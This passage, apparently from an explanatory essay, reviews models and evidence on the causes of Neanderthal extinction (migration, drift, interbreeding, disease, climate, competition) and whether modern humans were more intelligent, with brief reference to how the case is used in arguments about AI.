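Marcus Feldman, who co-authored the 2016 study of culture and competition, also worked with Oren Kolodny on a model in which neither species has any advantage. *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration* divides the land into territories, each with room for one band. At first, Neanderthals fill Europe and modern humans fill Africa. At each step, a randomly chosen band dies out and a copy of another band from the same continent takes its place, regardless of species. Occasionally, a band from Africa takes the empty place in Europe instead.

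If migration goes only from Africa to Europe, the Neanderthals always disappear in the end, because new migrants can replace modern humans who die out in Europe, but no one can replace the Neanderthals. Suppose that Europe has room for 100 bands. The descendants of a newly established band of modern humans then have only a 1 in 100 chance of taking over the continent. But after 500 such bands have settled, the chance that none has succeeded is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1 percent.

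Kolodny and Feldman also let Neanderthals migrate to Africa in their model. Modern humans still had better odds if their homeland was larger. If Africa had twice as many bands as Europe, it would send out twice as many migrants, and each modern human band established in Europe would be twice as likely to take over there as a Neanderthal band established in Africa.

They then checked whether chance could have eliminated the Neanderthals quickly enough. If Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50, and the two species overlapped for 12,000 years, chance could explain the disappearance if each territory changed hands at least once every 500 years or so, or about 24 times in total. Fitting 24 changes into the 2,600 to 5,400 years of overlap that Higham's team estimated for Europe would require one every 110 to 225 years. Chance could still be the explanation, but territories would have to change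 hands faster than seemed necessary in 2017.

Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, compared chance directly with a modern human advantage. They arranged 100 bands in a line, with 50 Neanderthal bands at one end and 50 modern human bands at the other. When a band at the border dies, its two neighbours compete for the empty place, and modern humans win with probability *p*. The chance that they eventually take the whole line is

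1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)⁵⁰)

The probability of this outcome is 50 percent if *p* is 0.5, 88 percent if *p* is 0.51, and 98 percent if *p* is 0.52, so an advantage too small for archaeologists to detect would have made it almost certain.

An advantage also speeds up replacement. With *p* at 0.5, which is pure chance, the border wanders back and forth, and replacement takes about five times as long as it does at 0.55. If the real process took 10,000 years, the average band would have lasted only 4 years at 0.5, compared with 20 years at 0.55. Shultz and colleagues consider 4 years impossible because a band couldn't raise a generation of children in that time. But the 4-year figure depends heavily on their choice of 100 bands. It would be 16 years with 50 bands and 1 year with 200.

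Their other evidence is that archaeologists have found no Neanderthal bones or tools in Africa. Under pure chance, Neanderthals should often have pushed deep into modern human territory before they lost. Shultz and colleagues add that modern humans replaced archaic Africans, Neanderthals and Denisovans, which would happen by luck only one time in eight (0.5³). This argument is weaker, because one in eight isn't very unlikely, and if modern humans were more numerous each time, chance alone would have favoured them.

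The two teams disagree partly about what counts as an advantage. Kolodny and Feldman assume one-way migration because the Levant, on the eastern Mediterranean, seems to have been the southern limit of the Neanderthals' range. Shultz and colleagues reply that one-way migration and a larger homeland may be hidden advantages. If modern humans could settle in Europe but Neanderthals couldn't settle in Africa, something must explain the difference.

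On balance, a small advantage fits the evidence better than pure chance, mainly because modern humans replaced Neanderthals fairly quickly and the replacement went in only one direction. But Shultz and colleagues use "advantage" to mean biological fitness, and stress that it doesn't imply greater intelligence. They would even count a change in climate that hurt only Neanderthals as a fitness explanation. Their result makes luck less likely, but doesn't show that modern humans won through superior ability.

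### Did modern humans absorb them?

The Neanderthal DNA in living people shows that modern humans absorbed some Neanderthals, but not that this is why the Neanderthals disappeared. Neves and Serva (2011), in *Extremely rare interbreeding events can explain Neanderthal DNA in modern humans*, estimated how little interbreeding could explain that DNA. In their model, the two populations share a region, which one survives depends only on chance, and a few individuals occasionally change groups and have children there. From about 140 million simulations, they kept the million in which the Neanderthals died out and the surviving population had 1 to 4 percent Neanderthal DNA. The best fit was an exchange of one pair every 77 generations, although the average among the successful simulations was one pair every 12.

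Interbreeding that rare could not have absorbed a population. In this model, the Neanderthals disappear through drift, and interbreeding leaves only a trace of their DNA. The true rate of interbreeding was probably higher, because the model assumes Neanderthal DNA was harmless, whereas natural selection removed much of it soon after the mixing.

Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, explain the disappearance mainly by interbreeding. In their model, small Neanderthal groups repeatedly take in a few modern humans from a far larger population. The newcomers have children with the residents, and their genes spread through the group. For example, if a group starts with nine Neanderthals for every modern human and everyone mates at random, then for any given gene 81 percent of their descendants will eventually have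 two Neanderthal copies, 18 percent will have one of each, and 1 percent will have two modern human copies. Later arrivals reduce the Neanderthal share further.

Amadei and colleagues calculate that small waves of immigration by modern humans could have replaced almost all Neanderthal DNA within 10,000 to 30,000 years. For example, if each wave replaced a tenth of a Neanderthal group, the Neanderthal share of the group's DNA would be 90 percent after one wave and about 2 percent (0.9³⁷) after 37. Neither population would have needed an advantage, and no group would have had to die out, because the Neanderthals' descendants would have gradually become modern humans.

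This timescale is longer than the overlap in Europe. Amadei and colleagues point out that modern humans and Neanderthals had already interbred more than 200,000 years ago, so dilution could have started early. But if it continued to the end, the last Neanderthals should have had plenty of recent modern human ancestry. According to Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, geneticists have nuclear DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived within the past 50,000 years, and have not identified recent modern human ancestry in any of them. They have also studied the genomes of 13 modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago. All 13 had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only 4 to 10 generations back.

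If the 16 Neanderthals were a random sample, the share of all late Neanderthals with recent modern human ancestry would probably be below 17 percent, because a higher share would leave less than a 5 percent chance of finding none in the sample. But many of the 16 come from a small part of northwestern Europe, and mixing may have been more common elsewhere. Even so, the absence of this ancestry is a serious problem for a model in which modern humans join Neanderthal groups.

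Absorption could have worked the other way round. If the children of mixed couples usually grew up among modern humans, Neanderthal groups would have lost parents and children without gaining any modern human DNA. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for the imbalance. Other possible reasons are that mixed children in Neanderthal groups had fewer surviving children of their own, or that the mixing affected only a few local groups. A steady loss of young adults would have been dangerous for an already small population, so absorption and the demographic explanation could both be partly right.

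### Could disease have decided the outcome?

Two populations that have lived apart for hundreds of thousands of years are likely to carry different diseases. *Disease transmission and introgression can explain the long-lasting contact zone* (Greenbaum, Getz and colleagues, 2019) uses this to explain why modern humans and Neanderthals lived near each other in the Levant for tens of thousands of years before modern humans spread quickly across Eurasia. It proposes that each population's diseases kept the other from advancing. Interbreeding then passed on genes that helped people resist the unfamiliar diseases, which weakened this barrier. If modern humans acquired enough resistance first, they could have moved into Neanderthal territory while their own diseases were still deadly to the Neanderthals.

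Degioanni and colleagues doubt that disease could have eliminated the Neanderthals everywhere. When they cut adult survival by 10 percent, their simulated population collapsed almost at once, much faster than the real one did. They also argue that an epidemic would have died out among such thinly spread groups before it reached most of them. The better-connected Neanderthals of Belgium would have been less vulnerable to inbreeding but more exposed to infection, so the new genomes weaken the case for inbreeding and slightly strengthen the case for disease. A disease that returned every few generations could also have caused a slower decline than the simulated one.

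### Which accounts still need modern humans?

The accounts differ in whether modern humans had to arrive and whether they needed any advantage once they did.

| Account | Did modern humans have to arrive? | Did they need an advantage? |
|---|---|---|
| Small numbers alone (Vaesen and colleagues) | No | No |
| Small numbers, with newcomers separating the groups (Vaesen and colleagues) | Yes | No |
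| Lower fertility (Degioanni and colleagues) | Only if they caused the hunger | Only if they caused it by being better at getting food |
| Migration and chance (Kolodny and Feldman) | Yes | No, but they needed one-way migration or a larger homeland |
| Dilution (Amadei and colleagues) | Yes | No, but they had to be far more numerous |
| Disease (Greenbaum and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in resistance to disease |

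Only explanations based on the Neanderthals' small numbers or a worsening climate give modern humans no role, and they imply that the timing of modern humans' arrival was a coincidence. In the others, modern humans were a cause but need not have been more intelligent or better organised. Kolodny and Feldman's model even includes competition for land, because a territory can hold only one band, but it does not assume that either side was better at winning it.

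In the debate about AI, Grunewald offered the Neanderthals as a counterexample to the idea that a weaker population is protected because fighting harms both sides and trade could benefit both. His point still holds if modern humans caused the extinction through numbers, disease or mere presence. The Neanderthals are also used to argue that a more capable population eliminates a less capable one. That argument is harder to defend, because in most of these accounts the Neanderthals could have been just as capable as the people who replaced them.

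## How do researchers weigh the causes against one another?

Most models of the Neanderthal extinction test one cause at a time. They can show that a cause was strong enough to produce the extinction, but not that it did. A few researchers have put several causes into one model, and one team asked specialists how much each cause contributed.

### Switching causes on and off

In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), Axel Timmermann of the IBS Center for Climate Physics in South Korea describes a model he built in which Neanderthals and modern humans spread across a map while temperature, rainfall and vegetation change. Both populations eat the same food, and a small fraction of them interbreed. According to Popular Archaeology, Timmermann could turn abrupt climate change, interbreeding or competition on and off and compare each result with the archaeological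 and genetic record.

The abrupt changes were Dansgaard–Oeschger events, in which the North Atlantic region warmed sharply within decades and then cooled again. In the model, these events mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but were not a major cause of the extinction as a whole. Timmermann also considered interbreeding a minor contributor, according to the paper's highlights as reprinted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Maybe we wiped Neanderthals out after all* (2020). The simulated Neanderthals died out realistically only when he made modern humans considerably better at exploiting scarce food.

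That result depends partly on how Timmermann set up the model. If two populations eat the same food, any lasting advantage eventually eliminates the weaker one, so he assumed much of what researchers would need to show to argue for competition. He also chose the size of the advantage to match the record, and he can't tell from the model where that advantage came from. Archaeology's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020) lists his suggestions as better hunting, stronger immune systems and higher birth rates. Stronger immune systems would make disease part of the explanation, though Timmermann attributes the extinction to competition.

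In a statement from the IBS Center for Climate Physics, Timmermann said the simulations show clearly that the Neanderthal extinction was the first major extinction our species caused. Another simulation supports only part of that conclusion. The preprint *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal* uses plant growth, herbivore numbers and pressure from rival predators to estimate how many people Europe could feed. In this model too, changes in the food supply can't explain the extinction across the continent, and the arrival of modern humans makes it more likely, even if they have no advantage over Neanderthals. The most important factor in the model is how well groups stay connected as populations repeatedly grow and shrink.

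Turning one cause off can also mislead researchers when several causes act together. Suppose the Neanderthal population would grow by 0.3 percent a year in good conditions, but a harsh climate lowers that rate by 0.25 percentage points and competition lowers it by 0.15. The population would still grow with either problem alone, but with both it shrinks by 0.1 percent a year, falling from 10,000 people to 100 in about 4,600 years. Turning off competition saves the Neanderthals, which makes competition look decisive. But turning off the harsh climate also saves them, and climate reduces the growth rate more than competition does.

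### Was a changing climate enough?

*The Neanderthal niche space of Western Eurasia 145 ka to 30 ka* estimates how much land had a climate that suited Neanderthals. Around the time they disappeared, that area was about as small as it had been roughly 65,000, 153,000 and 270,000 years ago, and they had survived all three periods. The study suggests that the arrival of modern humans may explain why they did not survive this time.

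The comparison isn't perfect, because the suitable area had also been shrinking, with interruptions, since a warm period about 125,000 years ago, and it never regained its earlier extent in the millennia before the extinction. The Neanderthals may therefore have been weaker when their last crisis began. The genetic evidence is compatible with this, since climate swings may have caused the contraction before their last expansion from southern France, according to a news release reprinted by Popular Archaeology.

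Iberia has some of the best evidence that Neanderthals began to decline before modern humans arrived. *Pathways at the Iberian crossroads* (Shao, Klein and colleagues, 2025) counts about 100 sites there with Neanderthal-type tools. Only about a dozen are likely to date from after 42,000 years ago, roughly when modern humans reached the north coast, and even those dates need checking. Neanderthals had probably abandoned most of the others before 45,000 years ago.

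In Shao and colleagues' simulation, Neanderthals are already declining and live mainly in coastal refuges when modern humans arrive. The researchers think that Heinrich Event 5, a severe cold phase around 50,000 years ago, probably hastened the decline. However, they used 99 of the known sites to estimate which land suited Neanderthals, and some of those sites may already have been empty in the period they simulated. The simulation makes a climate-driven decline in Iberia plausible, but it is not independent evidence that one happened.

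Climate probably reduced Neanderthal numbers and emptied some regions. The case that it eliminated them everywhere is weaker, because they had survived similar conditions before.

### Habitat and the links between groups

In *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026) tested climate and competition together by mapping where each population could have lived best, with separate maps for cold and mild phases. For modern humans, they used sites of the Aurignacian, an early modern human tool tradition. They then reconstructed the networks that the best regions could have formed.

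Burke and colleagues conclude that climate stress alone doesn't explain the Neanderthals' extinction, because good habitat remained for both populations throughout. Some core regions, notably southwestern Europe, could have sheltered people in bad periods and let them spread again afterwards. Southern Iberia could have done the same for Neanderthals.

The two populations also preferred slightly different habitats. According to ScienceAlert, their regions overlapped by no more than 5 percent at any time. Burke and colleagues therefore suggest that competition for resources may not have been the main cause. But in 2008 Banks and colleagues, who also used habitat models, had concluded that the two populations exploited similar niches. Such results seem to depend heavily on the sites, climate data and methods that researchers choose.

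Modern humans and Neanderthals could have competed strongly even if their ranges overlap little on a map, because herds cross the boundaries between regions and people can hunt outside their best habitat. Competition could even have caused the low overlap. If modern humans had already driven Neanderthals out of a valley, archaeologists would find few late Neanderthal sites there, and a model based on those sites might rate the valley as poor Neanderthal habitat.

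The weight of each cause also depends on which land the two populations shared. In western Europe, they overlapped in some of the core regions from which Neanderthals would have recovered, so Burke and colleagues think modern humans may have played a more active part in the extinction there. In southeastern Europe, the Neanderthals' regions were far apart and poorly connected, which would have left them more vulnerable to bad luck, the effects of small numbers, and absorption by modern humans.

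ScienceAlert reports that modern humans' best regions were better connected than Neanderthals', and quotes Burke calling such networks a "safety net". Groups could exchange news about migrating animals, form partnerships and use a neighbour's territory in a crisis. Good connections could have helped modern humans outlast Neanderthals and then occupy their land, which would count as a competitive advantage. But the maps only show how suitable regions were arranged and don't measure how often people visited one another. The genomes from Belgium also suggest that at least some late Neanderthals were well connected.

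### A survey of specialists

Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked researchers to rate how strongly each of several factors contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance, on a scale from 0 to 6. They analysed answers from 216 people. On average, demographic factors scored 3.41, environmental factors 3.08 and competitive factors 2.40. These are the scores for the individual factors:

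| Factor | Group in the survey | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Small population size | Demography | 4.44 |
| Climate | Environment | 3.20 |
| Modern humans' social advantages | Competition | 3.19 |
| Inbreeding | Demography | 3.12 |
| Chance swings in births and deaths | Demography | 3.03 |
| Epidemics | Environment | 2.76 |
| Allee effects, such as difficulty finding mates | Demography | 2.74 |
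| Modern humans' economic advantages | Competition | 2.63 |
| Modern humans' technological advantages | Competition | 2.60 |
| Modern humans' cognitive advantages | Competition | 2.19 |
| Modern humans' physical advantages | Competition | 1.51 |

Only small population size scored clearly higher than the other causes. Climate and social advantages were nearly tied, and none of the differences between neighbouring scores, from climate down to technological advantages, was statistically significant. Respondents also disagreed more about competition and the environment than about demography.

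The group averages understate support for competition because they average across separate advantages, any one of which could have been enough. A researcher who believed that modern humans won entirely through better social networks might give social advantages a 6 and the other four advantages a 0. Their competition score would be only 1.2, even though they considered competition decisive. The survey also asked about competition only in terms of advantages, so respondents had no obvious place to record a belief in competition between equals, decided by numbers or luck.

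Epidemics are similarly hard to classify. Vaesen and colleagues counted them as environmental, but modern humans may have brought the diseases. The average also leaves out the 30 percent of respondents who answered "don't know" about epidemics. Amadei and colleagues treat interbreeding as a fourth type of explanation, but the questionnaire didn't list it, and only two respondents added absorption under "other factors".

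The sample may not represent the field. Vaesen and colleagues emailed 622 researchers who had recently published articles mentioning Neanderthals in any of 11 journals, and 29 percent of those who received the invitation responded. They recruited others through Dusseldorp's Twitter account. About half of the 216 respondents had argued in their own recent work that population size was important, so the high score partly reflects how many had already taken that position.

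The respondents answered in 2020, and they might rate inbreeding lower now that the Belgian genomes have weakened the case for a long genetic decline. The survey is a useful record of what specialists believed, but it doesn't show which of them were right.

### Is demography a separate cause?

The philosophers Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, object to the ranking itself. Without population size, the average for demography falls to 2.96, below the environment's 3.08. Population size is an awkward item in a list of causes because extinction *is* a fall in population size to zero. A respondent could have meant that small numbers made the Neanderthals vulnerable, or only that their numbers fell.

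Currie and Meneganzin accept that small numbers can be a "difference-maker", a factor without which events would have gone differently. But they deny that demography is an alternative to competition and climate, because competition and climate both change a population through births, deaths and movement. They draw an analogy with the Black Death. Urbanisation helped the plague spread through Europe by crowding the towns, so it would make little sense to ask whether urbanisation or crowding contributed more.

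The demographic models have the same problem. The hunger that may have lowered young women's fertility could have come from climate or competition. If migrants from Africa kept arriving because Africa had room for more bands, Africa's environment is part of the explanation. If Neanderthal groups were small, their size also needs explaining.

Suppose a valley can feed 500 Neanderthals, and a run of harsh winters leaves only 100 alive. If their numbers can grow by at most 0.8 percent a year, and growth slows as the valley fills, they will reach 400 in about 350 years.

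Suppose modern humans then settle in the half-empty valley and eat enough of the game to keep the Neanderthals at 100. Another run of equally bad winters cuts them to 20. A few unlucky years, or a generation with too few daughters, could then wipe them out. The last Neanderthals die of bad luck, but they were vulnerable to it because the cold had shrunk their population and competition had kept it from recovering. They would probably have survived if modern humans had not moved in.

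Mountain gorillas show that small numbers alone don't make extinction imminent. Currie and Meneganzin cite genetic evidence that these gorillas have survived at very low numbers for thousands of generations, despite low genetic diversity and many harmful mutations. Poaching and people moving into their habitat probably caused their more recent and severe decline. Neanderthals had also lived in small populations long before they disappeared, so their low numbers may have been a long-standing condition rather than the change that led to their extinction.

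Currie and Meneganzin also reject the idea that researchers should prefer a chance explanation unless the evidence rules it out. In an experiment, the null hypothesis is that an apparent effect is only noise. A model in which chance migration replaced the Neanderthals is different because it describes particular past events and needs its own evidence. It isn't automatically simpler either, since an explanation based only on competition also has one main cause.

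But Currie and Meneganzin's claim that demography is never independent seems too strong. If two populations faced the same climate and the same rival, the smaller one could still die out because it was more vulnerable to bad luck. They accept that chance swings in births and deaths needn't involve climate or competition. Their argument is a better objection to treating a falling population as its own explanation than to treating a small starting population as a cause.

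### Necessary, largest or sufficient?

The claim that competition ended the Neanderthals can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

Without modern humans, the Neanderthals would probably have survived for at least some thousands of years longer. They had already survived similar climates and long periods of low numbers, and in both continent-wide simulations the arrival of modern humans contributed to their extinction. The main evidence against this view is that Neanderthals in Iberia seem to have declined before modern humans arrived, and that small populations sometimes died out without any rival in the 2019 simulations by Vaesen and colleagues. It is much less certain that they would still be alive today, because the area with a suitable climate was smallest about 31,000 years ago, after they had disappeared.

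Even if modern humans made the difference, competition wasn't necessarily the reason. They could also have brought diseases or absorbed small groups.

Nobody knows whether competition was the largest factor. Timmermann's simulations suggest that it was, Burke and colleagues suggest that it may not have been, and the specialists in the survey gave it the lowest average rating. The answer may also vary by region, with competition mattering more in western Europe than in the Balkans. When several causes together push a population below the level at which it can replace itself, there may be no single correct way to divide responsibility among them.

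In some models, such as Flores's, competition alone is enough to drive Neanderthals extinct. Researchers can't tell from the archaeological record whether it would have been enough to eliminate a large, well-connected Neanderthal population in a stable climate, because the Neanderthals whom modern humans met were already few and the climate kept changing.

The argument about AI doesn't always require that competition alone was enough to destroy the Neanderthals. The possibility claim requires only that they would have survived without competition from modern humans, even if cold and small numbers also contributed to their extinction. The default claim requires more, because it covers populations that are neither small nor already in trouble. If competition destroyed the Neanderthals only because they were already few and struggling, their extinction is weak evidence about what would happen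 to a population in better condition.

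## Were modern humans more intelligent than the Neanderthals?

The argument from the Neanderthals to AI assumes that modern humans outcompeted them through superior ability, which people usually take to be intelligence. Nobody can test how well a Neanderthal reasoned, so researchers look for clues in skulls, genes and tools. They have found differences, but they haven't shown that any of these made modern humans more intelligent.

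### Brains and skulls

Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, but their skulls were longer and lower. *Modern human changes in regulatory regions implicated in cortical development* attributes the rounder modern human skull largely to the way the brain grows and matures. The difference in shape suggests that some parts of the brain also differed in size.

One possible difference is in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which helps to coordinate movement and thought. Researchers used a computer to deform scans of living people's brains until they fitted Neanderthal skulls, and estimated that Neanderthals had a smaller cerebellum. They argued that a larger cerebellum can process more because it consists of many identical units. In Scientific American, an expert named Bruner warned that the method would miss any brain changes after the two lineages separated, because it starts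 from a modern brain.

Neanderthal DNA still affects the shape of living people's skulls. *Neanderthal-Derived Genetic Variation Shapes Modern Human Cranium and Brain* (2017) used brain scans of healthy people of European descent. Those with more Neanderthal variants tended to have skulls more like a Neanderthal's, and their brains differed in the visual cortex and in a groove called the intraparietal sulcus. This is good evidence that the variants influence the brain, but a difference in shape doesn't show whether Neanderthals or modern humans could reason better.

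### Genes tested in cells, mice and living people

Fewer than a hundred human proteins have a change that appears in nearly all living people but not in Neanderthals. Geneticists can put the older version of the gene for one of these proteins into cells or animals and look for differences. Two genes, *TKTL1* and *NOVA1*, have attracted the most attention.

The modern human and Neanderthal versions of the gene *TKTL1* produce proteins that differ by a single amino acid. A team led by Anneline Pinson compared the two versions in animals, brain tissue and organoids (small clusters of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells). The modern version led to more neurons and more of one type of cell that generates them. The team suggested that this change had helped to enlarge the frontal lobe, which is important for planning.

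A few living people carry the older version. *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (Molz, Lana Alberro et al., 2025) found 62 carriers among about 455,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Five unrelated carriers had brain scans, and their frontal lobes mostly fell within the middle half of the range for 2,145 similar people without the older version.

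Molz and colleagues also looked at education. *TKTL1* is on the X chromosome, so a man who inherits the older version has no modern copy to compensate for it. Four of the nine men in this comparison had a degree. With so few men, the true share could be between about 14 and 79 percent, so a modest effect remains possible. But the result makes it unlikely that this one change gave modern humans a large mental advantage.

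The results for *NOVA1*, a gene that helps control how nerve cells process genetic instructions, are also mixed. According to *Unraveling Human Brain Development and Evolution Using Organoid Models*, organoids with the older version were smaller, had rougher surfaces, grew more slowly and contained more dying cells, and the activity of 277 genes differed. But another laboratory made the same change in different stem cells and didn't see these effects (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025, *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*).

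Tajima and colleagues instead gave mice the modern human version. The mice developed normally and had brains of normal size, but they vocalised differently as pups and as adults. The change also altered how their brains processed the instructions from certain genes, including some involved in vocalisation. Tajima and colleagues suggest that the modern human version may have contributed to the development of spoken language. That is possible, but changes in mouse calls are weak evidence about human language.

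Another gene, *FOXP2*, is a reason for caution. Families with a damaged copy have severe speech problems, and the human version has two changes that the chimpanzee version lacks, so researchers thought it might be a key to human language. They later found that Neanderthals and Denisovans had the same two changes.

### Tools, weapons and ornaments

In one of the best-known cases for a mental difference, the archaeologist Thomas Wynn and the psychologist Frederick Coolidge (2004) proposed that modern humans had better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and that this made them more inventive. Wynn and Coolidge (2008) pointed out that Neanderthals never made hunting weapons more elaborate than stone-tipped spears, and argued that the basic design of Neanderthal tools hardly changed in 200,000 years.

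*Neandertal Demise* (Villa and Roebroeks, 2014) tested such claims by comparing Neanderthals with modern humans who lived in Africa and southwestern Asia between 200,000 and 40,000 years ago. It reviewed eleven explanations for the Neanderthals' extinction, nine of which gave modern humans some advantage, and concluded that the archaeological evidence supported none of them.

| Claimed advantage of modern humans | What Villa and Roebroeks found |
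|---|---|
| More innovation | Neanderthal toolmaking changed over time and varied by region, at a pace similar to that in Africa |
| Better weapons | No solid evidence that modern humans already had bows or spear-throwers when they left Africa |
| A broader diet | Several Neanderthal sites contain birds, rabbits, aquatic foods or plants |
| Larger social networks | Both populations moved stone over similar distances |
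| More complex glues | Neanderthals were making pitch from birch bark by about 200,000 years ago |
| Organised camps | Some Neanderthal sites in Israel, Jordan and Europe had separate areas for different tasks |
| Symbolic objects | Neanderthals used pigments, eagle claws and ochre-stained shells |

Researchers have compared innovation in the two groups by looking at how long their toolmaking traditions lasted. Three late Neanderthal traditions in Europe each lasted about 30,000 years, while one modern human tradition in South Africa lasted about 20,000. Two earlier South African traditions were thought to have lasted less than 10,000 years each, which suggested rapid change, but newer dates from one site suggest that they lasted much longer. Those dates are disputed, so toolmaking may still have changed somewhat faster in Africa.

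The evidence that modern humans had wider exchange networks than Neanderthals comes mainly from stone found far from its source. A flint from 100 kilometres away could have passed through several groups as a gift or in trade, or one person could have carried it the whole way. Villa and Roebroeks argue that archaeologists can rarely tell which happened. Modern humans may have had more contacts than Neanderthals, but the distances don't show that they did.

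Villa and Roebroeks excluded later periods from their review because modern humans kept inventing things after the Neanderthals disappeared. It would be unfair, for example, to call Neanderthals less intelligent for not painting Lascaux, which modern humans painted some 20,000 years after the Neanderthals were gone. But the exclusion also leaves out most of what modern humans did once they had settled in Europe, where any advantage should have been easiest to see. The review also covers only activities that leave durable traces. It undermines the usual evidence that modern humans were more intelligent, but it doesn't prove that the two were equally intelligent.

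### Later evidence from glue, fire and hunting

Neanderthals used birch pitch as glue, but they couldn't simply have scraped it off a trunk, because birch trees don't visibly ooze anything sticky. *Production method of the Königsaue birch tar documents cumulative culture in Neanderthals* (2023) examined pieces from Germany and concluded that Neanderthals had made them with an underground method that restricted the supply of air. They probably developed this method through generations of small improvements, a process that some researchers had thought only modern humans were capable of.

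However, Schmidt and Tennie (2024) point out in *Problems with two recent Petri net analyses of Neanderthal adhesive technology* that birch tar can also form by accident when bark burns next to a flat stone. A lump of tar therefore can't demonstrate complex thought without evidence of how it was made.

Glues made from several ingredients are harder to explain as accidents. Some researchers had cited mixtures of ochre and natural glues from Africa as evidence that modern humans there could reason by analogy and plan ahead. *Ochre-based compound adhesives at the Mousterian type-site document complex cognition* (2024) reported a similar glue from Le Moustier in France, the site that gave the main Neanderthal tool tradition its name. If these glues are evidence of complex thought in modern humans, they should count as evidence of it in Neanderthals too.

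Two discoveries announced in 2025 add to the evidence on fire and food. At Barnham in eastern England, archaeologists found baked clay, heat-cracked flint axes, and two fragments of pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck with flint. They concluded that people there could make fire about 400,000 years ago. The team thinks these people were early Neanderthals, though the site has no human bones. At Neumark-Nord in Germany, Neanderthals broke up the bones of at least 172 large animals about 125,000 years ago, apparently to extract the fat by heating them in water. That would have taken planning, because they had to collect enough bones in one place to make the work worthwhile.

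Neanderthals also made marks with no obvious practical use. They traced patterns with their fingers on the soft walls of La Roche-Cotard, a French cave, around 57,000 years ago. About 51,000 years ago, they cut regularly spaced lines into a giant deer's toe bone at Einhornhöhle in Germany, forming a geometric design. But such finds are rare compared with the ornaments and paintings that modern humans later left in Europe.

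### Does it matter how much they made?

Researchers disagree about what that rarity means. In *Neandertal–Modern Human Contact in Western Eurasia*, the archaeologist João Zilhão (2014) argues that even a few symbolic objects show that Neanderthals could think symbolically. His main example is the Grotte du Renne in France, where a layer with Neanderthal remains contained ornaments, bone tools and pigments. Some critics suspect that ornaments slipped down from younger layers. Zilhão replies that Neanderthals would still be symbolic even if only 4 of the 29 ornaments from one level were in their original place.

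Zilhão also accuses other researchers of a double standard. They ask for proof that nothing at the Grotte du Renne has moved, but they accept early dates for modern humans from sites with similar disturbances. He suspects that an old belief in evolution as progress still leads scholars to think of ancient people as primitive.

He also doesn't accept that Neanderthals copied their ornaments from modern humans, because in his chronology the ornaments appeared thousands of years before modern humans reached Europe. This argument is weaker now that geneticists have shown that modern humans lived at Ranis in Germany about 45,000 years ago, around the time the ornaments first appeared. But Neanderthals couldn't have copied the toe-bone design or the cave tracings from the people of Ranis, because both are older.

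Wynn, Overmann and Coolidge (2016), in *The false dichotomy*, argue that calling Neanderthals and modern humans indistinguishable means ignoring differences in their skulls, which have implications for how they thought. It also means playing down differences in how often, and to what degree, they did things such as making ornaments. The paper rejects the choice between calling Neanderthals identical to modern humans and calling them inferior. It argues that the two populations could have had different minds, and that the differences could have been large enough for natural selection to act on.

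This claim is more modest than critics sometimes assume. In their survey of specialists, Vaesen and colleagues wrote that Wynn's side believed modern human sophistication "markedly exceeded" that of Neanderthals, but they later withdrew this description in an *Author Correction* (2021).

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Zilhão is right that a single genuine ornament is enough to show that some Neanderthals *could* make one, however few are found. But numbers do matter for competition. For example, Neanderthals at the French site of Combe Grenal knew how to make bladelets, small blades that could be fitted into weapons, but these make up only about 5 percent of the tools in the relevant layers. A technique they rarely used wouldn't have fed many of them. Wynn and his co-authors are right that such differences need explaining, but a difference in minds is only one possible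 explanation.

Each side has also suspected the other of political motives. Wynn's side attributed claims of equality to extreme versions of social justice theory. To test for such bias, Vaesen and colleagues measured how agreeable the specialists in their survey were and asked about their attitudes to social hierarchy and to animals. They compared these results with the specialists' views on 11 possible causes of the extinction. Only 2 of the 33 correlations were significant at the usual threshold, about as many as chance would produce, and neither remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. People with strong political views may have declined to take part, but this evidence suggests that the disagreement is mostly about the archaeology.

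### How equal individuals can form unequal populations

One population can be much more capable than another even if its members are no more intelligent. Suppose that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of inventing a better spear during their life. An isolated population of 500 will produce the invention about once in 20 generations. A population of 5,000 whose groups exchange ideas will produce it about once in two generations, and everyone can then learn it.

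Larger populations are also less likely to lose what they know. In 2004, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they know. Most learners do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The average skill changes in each generation by

−*a* + *b* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

*N* is the number of people who learn from one another. *a* measures how far a typical learner falls short of the teacher, so it's larger for difficult techniques, and *b* measures how much learners' results vary. The expression rises with *N* because a larger group is more likely to include someone who matches or surpasses the teacher.

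Suppose *a* is seven times *b* for a difficult technique. If 1,000 people learn from one another, the bracket is about 7.5, so their average skill improves. If the same people live in four isolated groups of 250, the bracket is only about 6.1, and the skill declines in every group, although only the connections between people have changed.

Tests of this idea on real societies have given mixed results. On Pacific islands, larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. But several studies of hunter-gatherers found that the risk of running out of food predicted tool complexity better than population size did. The model also assumes that learners can recognise and reach the best expert, which may be unrealistic in a large population.

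Differences in group size or connectedness would still explain much of the archaeological record without any difference in intelligence. If Neanderthals lived in smaller or less connected groups, they could have invented ornaments and bladelets several times and lost them again. Gilpin and colleagues built a similar effect into their model of the Neanderthals' extinction.

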